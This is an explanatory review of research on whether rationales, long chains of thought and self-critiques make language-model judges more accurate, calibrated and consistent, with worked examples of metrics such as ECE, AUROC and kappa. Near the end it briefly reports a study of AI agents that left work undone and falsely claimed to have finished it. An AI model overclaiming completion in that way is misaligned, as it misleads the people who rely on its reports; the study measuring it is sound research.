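# Do a language model's explanations improve its self-evaluation? The evidence on rationales and self-critique

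## What is a model's self-evaluation, and how is its quality measured?

A language model's self-evaluation is its judgment of the quality or correctness of its own output. Someone shows the model a question and its answer, then asks whether the answer is right or how good it is on some scale. The same procedure works for answers written by another model or a person. In either case, the model is the judge and its decision is the verdict, which can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers.

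Judges often justify their verdicts in words, and this text is called a rationale. A critique is text that names faults in an answer, and it is a self-critique if the answer is the model's own. "Explanation" covers both, as well as a model's account of how it reached an answer. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether having to give reasons makes a judge more accurate, as seems natural to expect. The results depend a good deal on where in the process the explanation comes and on what the experiments measure.

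Developers now use such judgments to compare models on benchmarks, and coding agents use them to review code that the same model wrote. Some developers also train a model to prefer the better of two responses, and another language model can choose the better one instead of a human (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A judge's errors affect all of these uses. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the benchmark will report an accuracy of 57.5% instead of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes correcting this bias with a sample of human-labeled answers.

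### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

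This random picking is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, yet answers from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the results.

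There are two ways to get a verdict out of such a system. One is to let the model write and then find the verdict in its text. The other needs no writing. The researcher asks for "Yes" or "No", stops before the model has produced anything, and reads the probabilities of those two tokens. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to score whether an answer contains flaws, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) scored models' own answers in much the same way, using the word "True". The score holds more information than the written verdict, because at temperature 0 the model writes "Yes" both for an answer that scores 0.51 and for one that scores 0.99. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit degradation of the score,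 since it discards most of the information that could be used to rank the answers.

Numerical grades lose information in the same way. Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 9 gives one answer a 0.55 probability of a 7 and 0.45 of an 8, and another answer 0.55 of a 7 and 0.45 of a 6. If the judge writes its most likely grade, both answers get a 7, but their probability-weighted averages differ, at 7.45 and 6.55. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average picked the better of two texts more accurately than the most likely grade did in 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods, with GPT-4o and three smaller models as judges.

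Reading the probability of each verdict can give a different result from letting the model write its answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small open models which of two responses was better and told them to answer with a single character. Three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. On those pairs, swapping the order of the responses changed which one the verdict probabilities favored 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge could write first. Accuracy hardly changed, because the judges were near chance on these pairs with either method. The choice of method therefore matters most for studying a judge's biases.

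Relying on token probabilities also limits which models researchers can study. Villuri and colleagues used only open models because the interfaces of frontier judges do not expose these probabilities. With a closed model, researchers commonly ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80%". Stated confidence is a different quantity from token probability, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either can be reliable when the other is not.

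### Where an explanation can enter

A judge can write its rationale before the verdict. Each token a model writes depends on all the text before it, including its own, so the rationale can change the verdict, for better or worse. Running the same judge with and without the rationale, as Wang and colleagues did, tests this effect. Writing the rationale first also makes the probabilities at the verdict much less informative, because the judge has already stated its conclusion in the rationale. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that the verdict token merely repeats that conclusion.

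A rationale that a model writes after its verdict cannot change that verdict, though the request for a rationale might influence it, because the request is already in the prompt. It is still an open question whether the rationale gives the real reasons for the verdict and whether it helps a reader.

A model can also use a critique to revise its first answer. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model had to summarize the setting of a story and described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft. A fair test compares revisions made with and without a critique, because models may improve an answer simply by getting a second try. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained their models on both kinds of revision as separate tasks. In Zong, Liu and colleagues' *CritiCal* (2025),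 the model instead critiques its stated confidence, and the researchers look mainly for a better confidence estimate rather than a better answer.

Finally, the explanation may come from the answerer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers twice, once with only the answer and once with the reasoning that led to it as well. This reasoning was written to reach the answer, not to assess it, and if the answer is wrong, it may make the mistake look plausible.

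These are four different experiments, but the field's terms make them easy to confuse. "Chain of thought", the usual term for reasoning that a model writes before its final output, means the judge's own reasoning in Wang and colleagues' paper and the answerer's reasoning in Tu and colleagues'. A good result in one experiment does not carry over to another. A critique may list exactly what a revision needs without changing the verdict, because the judge would have rejected the answer anyway. A judge that evaluates better after working through a problem itself may still be misled by the answerer's reasoning.

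### What an explanation might improve

Most obviously, an explanation might make the model's verdict agree more often with the truth or, where there is no correct answer, with human raters. It might also improve calibration, the match between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, or lead to a better revised answer. Or it might improve a human reader's judgment without changing the model's own performance. For example, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them with the help of model-written critiques.

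Where each answer is right or wrong, the simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth. It can flatter a lazy judge. In Tu and colleagues' set of grade-school mathematics problems 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that approved everything would score 94%. For this reason they also report how often a judge approves an answer, how often it passes a wrong one and how often it rejects a right one. Another remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

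kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the judge that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.94, and kappa is 0.

For grades on a scale, papers usually report a correlation with human ratings, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of grades are to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's measures how similarly they rank the answers. Neither detects a judge that is always too strict. If human raters give four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though every grade is three points too low. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the deviation. It also measures how reliable a single human reviewer is, because that limits how much agreement can be expected from a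 judge. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the various correlations are all the same number for yes-or-no verdicts, so reporting several of them adds no evidence.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70%, 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

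ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

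The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, the AUROC is how often you win. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The twenty answers contain twelve right and eight wrong ones, which makes 96 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs and the lower in 24, and the other 48 are ties. With each tie counted as half a win, the AUROC is (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5, so the model's two levels of confidence carry no information about which answers are right.

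Now suppose that the model gives 60% every time. Twelve of its twenty answers are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy and the ECE falls to 0. The AUROC is still 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but it is poorly calibrated, because the answers it gives 80% are never right.

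| Confidence on twenty answers, twelve of them right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten and 60% on ten, with six right in each group | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| 90% on the right answers, 80% on the wrong ones | 0.38 | 1 | 0.262 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score combines calibration with what *EpiCaR* (2026) and the statistical literature call resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence. It is therefore a useful check on the other two measures, but you can't tell from the score alone which of them has changed. The model that always gives 60% has a better Brier score than the one that separates right from wrong perfectly. The separating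 model is easier to repair, though, because someone with a few labelled answers could read its 90% as "right" and its 80% as "wrong". Relabelling can't help the other model, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

In practice, too, one measure can improve while others get worse. When Zong and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B critique its stated uncertainty on a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.3%, but its ECE worsened from 0.283 to 0.308 and its AUROC dropped from 0.507 to 0.464.

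Timing complicates the comparison for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence given before the reasoning estimates the model's chance of solving the question, while confidence given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. For a given question, the earlier confidence should be the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong, so a change in confidence after reasoning doesn't show that the earlier estimate was faulty.

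Both main measures also have weaknesses. The ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers. For example, putting all twenty answers of the table's last model into one group lowers its ECE from 0.38 to 0.26. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC reflects the share of errors a reviewer would catch, averaged over every possible amount of reviewing, from none of the answers to all of them. That average includes amounts few people would review, such as 80% of a model's answers. In one of their experiments, two scores had AUROCs that were not statistically distinguishable, yet one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only one answer in twenty could be reviewed.

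Developers rarely publish calibration measurements for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

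## Does writing a rationale make a judge's verdict more accurate?

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested how asking for a rationale affects the ratings of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It rated news summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated, on qualities such as coherence and fluency. The prompt ended in one of four ways:

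- "Score only" allowed nothing but a number.
- "Free text" asked, for example, how coherent the text was on a scale starting at 1, and left the form of the answer open.
- "Rate-explain" asked for a rating and then an explanation of it.
- "Analyze-rate" asked for an analysis and then a rating.

For each text, they drew 20 samples and averaged the ratings. The table shows Pearson's correlation between these averages and the human ratings. "Groundedness" is whether a reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation.

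| Quality rated | Score only | Free text | Rate-explain | Analyze-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency with the article | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
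| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |
| Average of the eight | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

Both prompts that ask for reasons did better than "score only" on all eight qualities. A gain is expected from analyze-rate, because the model has already written its analysis when it picks the number. Rate-explain asks for the number first, so the explanation cannot affect it, but the average correlation still rose from 0.394 to 0.517, almost three quarters of the gain from analyze-rate. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the wording of the prompt and not from the reasons.

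Chiang and Lee conjecture that a model that has to explain its rating tends to pick one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to people's are easier to explain. Their "free text" results leave little for this conjecture to account for. That prompt did not ask for an explanation, and GPT-3.5 mostly replied with a single number, as it did under "score only". The correlation with human ratings was still higher than under "score only" on seven of the eight qualities, and higher than under rate-explain on four. On average, asking for an explanation raised the correlation by only 0.03 over the free text prompt.

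The "score only" prompt may simply have been a poor one that made the others look good. Its correlations dropped a lot when Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, and they also dropped when the prompt began with an instruction to act as a human annotator. The correlations for the prompts that ask for reasons hardly changed in either test. But the free-text prompt also differs from "score only" in other ways: it phrases the request as a question and states which end of the scale is low. The experiment therefore can't show which part of the wording mattered.

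Analyze-rate and rate-explain both ask for reasons and differ only in the order, so the difference between their results is the best estimate of what the reasons contribute. Analyze-rate did better on seven of the eight qualities, by 0.046 on average. The largest gain was in groundedness, where the judge has to check a reply against a given fact. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better overall, and advised users always to ask for an explanation or an analysis.

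### Explaining the task instead of the answer

The "score only" wording came from G-Eval, a scoring method that Liu and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. G-Eval also has the model write a list of evaluation steps for the task. The prompt describes the task, defines the quality to be rated and ends with "Evaluation steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list, which is then included in the prompt for every text. Liu and colleagues called this "auto chain-of-thought", but the model writes the steps before seeing any of the texts, so they can't contain reasons for a particular verdict.

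The steps had mixed effects when Chiang and Lee tested them with GPT-3.5. For summaries, the steps raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450, with smaller gains for consistency and relevance, but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. For chatbot replies, they did not significantly change the correlation for three qualities and reduced it for groundedness. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the steps often just paraphrased criteria already in the prompt.

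*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared G-Eval with analyze-rate on newer models, using one rating per text at temperature 0. Writing an analysis first no longer reliably helped. On chatbot replies, the analysis raised the average correlation from 0.575 to 0.639 with Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.665 to 0.691 with Mistral-Large 2, but lowered it from 0.683 to 0.659 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.597 to 0.555 with Command R+. On summaries, it again helped Mistral-Large 2 and hurt Command R+, but made little difference for the two Claude models. *PRIMEAPE*, covered in a later section, also found that rationales do not consistently raise agreement with people.

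The number of samples also mattered. When Claude 3 Sonnet judged summaries, the analysis raised the average rank correlation by only 0.009 with a single rating, but by 0.046 when Wu and colleagues averaged 20 ratings. Wang and colleagues found that a rationale often narrows the spread of a judge's scores, which hurts the judge's performance, as the next section describes.

Wu and colleagues' own method, SEEval, has the model explain the task in more depth. The model describes, once for each quality, what the instructions mean, what is new in them and how they relate to what it already knows. This text then goes into every prompt, as G-Eval's steps do. SEEval's average correlation was the highest for all four models on both datasets, though sometimes by a small margin. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on chatbot replies, for example, it scored 0.690 against G-Eval's 0.683. In these tests, explaining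 the task once for each quality worked better than analyzing every answer separately.

### Short rationales and consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the largest set of judges with and without a rationale, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They ran thirteen models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on a benchmark called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality.

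SAGE measures only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent, so it needs no human labels. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question and sees each pair in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. In the main experiment, the prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict. In a second run, it allowed only the verdict.

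On the easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without the explanation. The share of conflicting pairs rose from 22% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 7.2% to 8.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. On the hard pairs, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. The share of conflicting pairs rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-30B and fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

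Feng and colleagues attribute this split to ability, arguing that weaker judges need to write an explanation but the strongest do not. Their data fit this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges on the hard pairs, yet it improved from 50% to 42% (lower is better) without explanations, and the small Qwen3-4B barely changed. Some of the thirteen judges, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. Telling them to output only the verdict removes the explanation but not the chain of thought before it, so the experiment does not test how they judge without reasoning.

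The type of question also seems to matter. On easy mathematics questions, twelve of the thirteen judges were more consistent when they wrote an explanation, including the three that did better without one on the easy pairs overall. On hard mathematics questions, nine of the thirteen were more consistent without one. Ties may have something to do with this, because six answers by the same model to a mathematics problem may often reach the same result, and a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures.

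The main limitation of this evidence is that it measures consistency, and a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for instance by always choosing the longer answer. Feng and colleagues show that judges with better SAGE scores also make fewer errors on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known correct verdicts, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 becomes more accurate when it judges without writing an explanation.

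The same caution applies to their finding that the two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0% when the judge first wrote its own rubric for a question and then used it for all 15 pairs. Like G-Eval's steps, the rubric is an explanation of the task, though it is specific to one question. A fixed standard tends to make verdicts more consistent whether or not it is a good one.

### Long chains of thought

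A requested rationale is usually much shorter than a reasoning model's chain of thought, so the two need separate tests.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with their chain of thought ("thinking") switched on and off, keeping the model and prompt the same. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, in which one response is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts without and with thinking.

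| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

All three models gained about 20 percentage points on the "Reasoning" category, which consists of mathematics and code. "Chat Hard" includes responses that are eloquent but wrong, or that answer a slightly different question from the one asked. The two larger models gained a lot in this category, but the smallest stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. On ordinary chat, the 4B model was already right 95% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

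In mathematics and code, thinking also corrected many more verdicts than it spoiled. Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4B judge was right only with thinking on 16.6% of these items and right only without it on 1.7%. In ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking helped only slightly more often than it hurt.

Other results also favor thinking. With thinking, the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 91% of pairs, up from 83%. When another model had padded out the worse response, the judge's verdict held 83% of the time, compared with 74% without thinking. In a test in 23 languages, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, again with a large gain in mathematics and code and none in ordinary chat. Thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised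 it by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

However, the judges still wrote some text when thinking was turned off. Jayarao and colleagues' estimates of computation imply that, before or around its verdict, the 4B judge wrote very roughly a quarter as much as with thinking in most categories and a smaller fraction in mathematics and code, so the comparison is between a long text and a short one.

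*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison. Its prompt for the judge without reasoning explicitly requires "a short explanation" before the verdict. The paper tests Qwen3 models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a collection of difficult response pairs from fields such as mathematics, programming and college-level knowledge. Long reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. It used about 19 times as many tokens for the smallest model and six times as many for the other two.

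These gains are in addition to any gains from the short explanation, so neither experiment shows how a judge that writes nothing would compare. Both experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges have less room to improve because they already do better than smaller ones without long reasoning. Feng and colleagues tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more effort made it only slightly more consistent.

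### Which tasks gain and which do not

The clearest gains are in mathematics and code. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two responses counted how often 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contains a second factor of 7. The judge with a short explanation preferred the wrong response because its steps were more detailed. The judge with long reasoning did the calculation itself, got 8 and chose correctly. The extra text gave the judge the right answer, which it could not get by looking at the responses.

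A rationale helps less with factual recall, which involves no such calculation. Writing more text is unlikely to supply a fact the judge doesn't know, and a judge that knows the fact needs little text to apply it. Asked to compare two explanations of why Mars is red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide, both versions of the judge chose iron oxide. Zhang and colleagues report that the two usually agree on such questions. Across their benchmarks, the gains on knowledge and safety were small, and in some cases there were losses.

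The losses occur when the reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations. On a medical multiple-choice question about testing sensation, the long-reasoning judge criticized the better response for not explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is preferable to a 256 Hz one. It also decided that the question was mainly about vibration sense, and it reached the wrong verdict. The short-explanation judge chose correctly, though partly for the superficial reason that the response was detailed. The same preference for detail had misled it on the mathematics problem.

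Judging safety often requires knowing a policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking harder. Jayarao and colleagues gave their non-thinking judges a written rubric for each type of question. On safety, the 4B judge scored 95.3% with the rubric, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric, and the difference was larger for the 1.7B judge. But the rubrics nearly gave the judges the answer. For example, the rubric for dangerous requests stated that the correct behavior was to refuse. The result shows that it helps to tell a judge what to look for, but not whether thinking would also help a judge that has been told.

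A judge may not need to write anything to form an overall impression of quality. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to predict how satisfied users were with chatbot conversations. Its predictions agreed with expert ratings at 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.62 when the same model, Qwen3-14B, wrote out its judgment. The comparison is uneven because the first method had learned from about 700 expert ratings and the writing judge had not. Still, the result shows that the activations contained much of the relevant information before the model wrote anything.

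On coherence, however, M-Prometheus, a judge trained to write critiques, did slightly better (0.52) than activations read from a model of the same family and size (0.47). Sun and colleagues suggest that judging coherence requires step-by-step deduction, which a written critique provides.

Predicting which verdicts need long reasoning would save a lot of computation, but judges seem unable to do it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason about a given pair, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate network, trained on examples of when reasoning had helped, chose better. With two 8-billion-parameter judges derived from Llama 3.1, it reached 80.9% accuracy using 2.9 times as much computation as short explanations. Using long reasoning every time took 4.1 times as much and reached 79.9%.

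## How much do explanations vary from sample to sample, and what does that do to the score?

A judge that writes its rationale first could have written many others. Because of sampling, one run may begin by praising a summary's structure and the next by pointing out a wrong date. The score then follows from whichever rationale the judge happened to write. This gives the score two sources of randomness, which a standard result in statistics separates. If S is the score and R the rationale,

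Var(S) = E[Var(S|R)] + Var(E[S|R]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains in the score after the judge has written its rationale. It measures how much the score varies when the rationale is held fixed, averaged over all rationales. The second term measures how much the average score differs between rationales. Reading the token probabilities after one rationale gives an estimate of the first term only, because detecting the second takes at least two rationales.

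Suppose a judge gives answer A an 8 after 60% of its rationales and a 4 after the other 40%, which point out a mistake. Answer B always gets a 7. Each rationale fully determines the score, so the first term is 0 and all the variance comes from the second. A's mean score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The variance is 0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4² = 3.84, and the standard deviation is 1.96. Someone who runs the judge once sees no sign of this uncertainty and has a 60% chance of finding A ahead of B. A's most common score is also higher than B's 7, although its mean is lower.

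Averaging the scores from ten independent rationales reduces the standard error to 1.96 / √10 = 0.62. That is still about as large as the gap between the two answers, and A's average comes out above 7 about 17% of the time. Voting instead favors A, because it ignores how far A falls behind when the judge notices the mistake. If each of eleven rationales counts as one vote for the answer with the higher score, A wins about 75% of the time, and adding more votes makes A more likely to win.

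### One rationale narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues found that their judges usually did better with the mean grade than with the most likely one. They also tested how a rationale changes the distribution of grades. They ran GPT-4o and three smaller judges, with and without a short rationale, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, judging without a rationale did better in 30 of 40 cases.

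The narrower distribution helps explain this. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, the average spread of its scores was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. Once the judge writes its rationale, it puts nearly all the probability on one grade. The mean then hardly differs from the most likely grade, and two answers of slightly different quality can easily get the same score.

A narrower spread does not mean that the judgment is less uncertain overall. Wang and colleagues used one prompt for each setting and generated one rationale for each judgment, always taking the most likely token, so the spread they measured with a rationale reflects only the uncertainty left after that one text. Their 30 wins out of 40 are therefore evidence against relying on a single rationale, but they don't show how well an average over many would do. In the SEEval results from the previous section,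 writing an analysis helped Claude 3 Sonnet much more when the researchers averaged 20 ratings than when they used one, which suggests that averaging matters.

The smaller judges were an exception, because they needed the rationale when choosing directly between two answers. This fits other researchers' finding that reasoning helps small models more.

Rounding a judge's score to a single grade makes its judgments less consistent even without a rationale. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, compared the scores a judge gave to individual answers with its direct choices between the same answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. Their method, which asks for grades on a finer scale and takes the probability-weighted mean, cut this to 14.89%. Part of the improvement may come from how they count conflicts. Tied scores count as a conflict if the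 judge prefers one answer when comparing them directly, and means are much less likely to tie than whole-number grades.

Long chains of thought have a similar effect. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verdict probabilities are "sharply peaked" once a reasoning model has written its chain of thought. Two other possible signs of doubt were no more useful. The length-adjusted probabilities of the chains of thought varied little, and the model almost always reported high confidence when asked. The researchers had to run the judge again to find out whether another chain of thought would lead to a different verdict.

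### How often a second run changes the verdict

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each with the same prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of ratings. For judging whether a summary was factually consistent with an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. All three were less consistent on MT-Bench, where even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Prompting for a chain of thought did not make the judges more reliable.

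These judges sampled their text at random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that randomness, but reruns can still differ. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. GPT-4.1 saw each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether the prompt counted as a win, a loss or a tie. With the standard instructions and a temperature of 0, repeating the run changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts.

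Yorke also tested other versions of the instructions. In the four that had the judge reason before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the four that allowed only the verdict. This difference is expected. At temperature 0, rounding errors can change a token only when two candidates are almost equally likely. A judge that writes only a verdict runs this risk about once, while a rationale of several hundred tokens has many points where a rounding error could change the rest of the text.

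However, with Arena-Hard's standard criteria, the verdict-only instructions also left out writing a reference answer and looking for errors. Yorke's alternative criteria put accuracy first and had no reference-answer step, and there the drop was even larger, from 19.3% to 2.0%. The verdict-only judge also called many more ties: with the standard criteria, the share rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. It was more repeatable, but Yorke had no correct verdicts to compare it with, so the experiment can't show whether it was more accurate. At temperature 0, a judge will give the same verdict every time even if it only slightly favors one answer.

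A judge can write an explanation before each verdict and still give stable verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature 0, each writing an explanation before its verdict. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed older model. On Arena-Hard, the chance that two runs would disagree about a comparison was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari did not rule out that the cloud service sometimes returned a stored result instead of running the judge again, so the true rates may be higher.

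Yorke thinks the output format may be the main reason for the much higher rate of 21.2%, because the verdict-only results are within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges explained their verdicts too, so the presence of an explanation can't account for the difference. Yorke's other suggestions are more convincing, namely that the two models in that experiment were almost evenly matched, which leads to many close calls, and that each outcome depended on two verdicts instead of one.

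Close calls account for much of the instability in both experiments. On prompts where Yorke's judge had called an exact tie in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where it had a strong preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, any given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In about three quarters of those comparisons, at least two of the ten runs disagreed with the rest.

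Judges can be much more stable on well-defined questions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left part of its work undone, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed to have finished. It judged each case eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In a smaller check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna judged 82 pairs twice and gave the same verdict both times on 86.6% of them. The same paper tested Jev, a decision model that gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed, all of them where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

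Run-to-run variation also affects how to read the consistency results in the previous section. Feng and colleagues counted how often a judge's verdict changed when they swapped the order of two answers. Some of those changes would have occurred without the swap, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Their measure therefore combines a preference for the first or second position with randomness, and a rationale could affect either.

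### Why overall scores change so little

A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, so changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Between Yorke's first two runs with the standard instructions, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other, so the overall score moved by only about one point on a scale of 100. Feng and colleagues' measure, the share of conflicting pairs, was also stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points over ten runs of Qwen3-4B.

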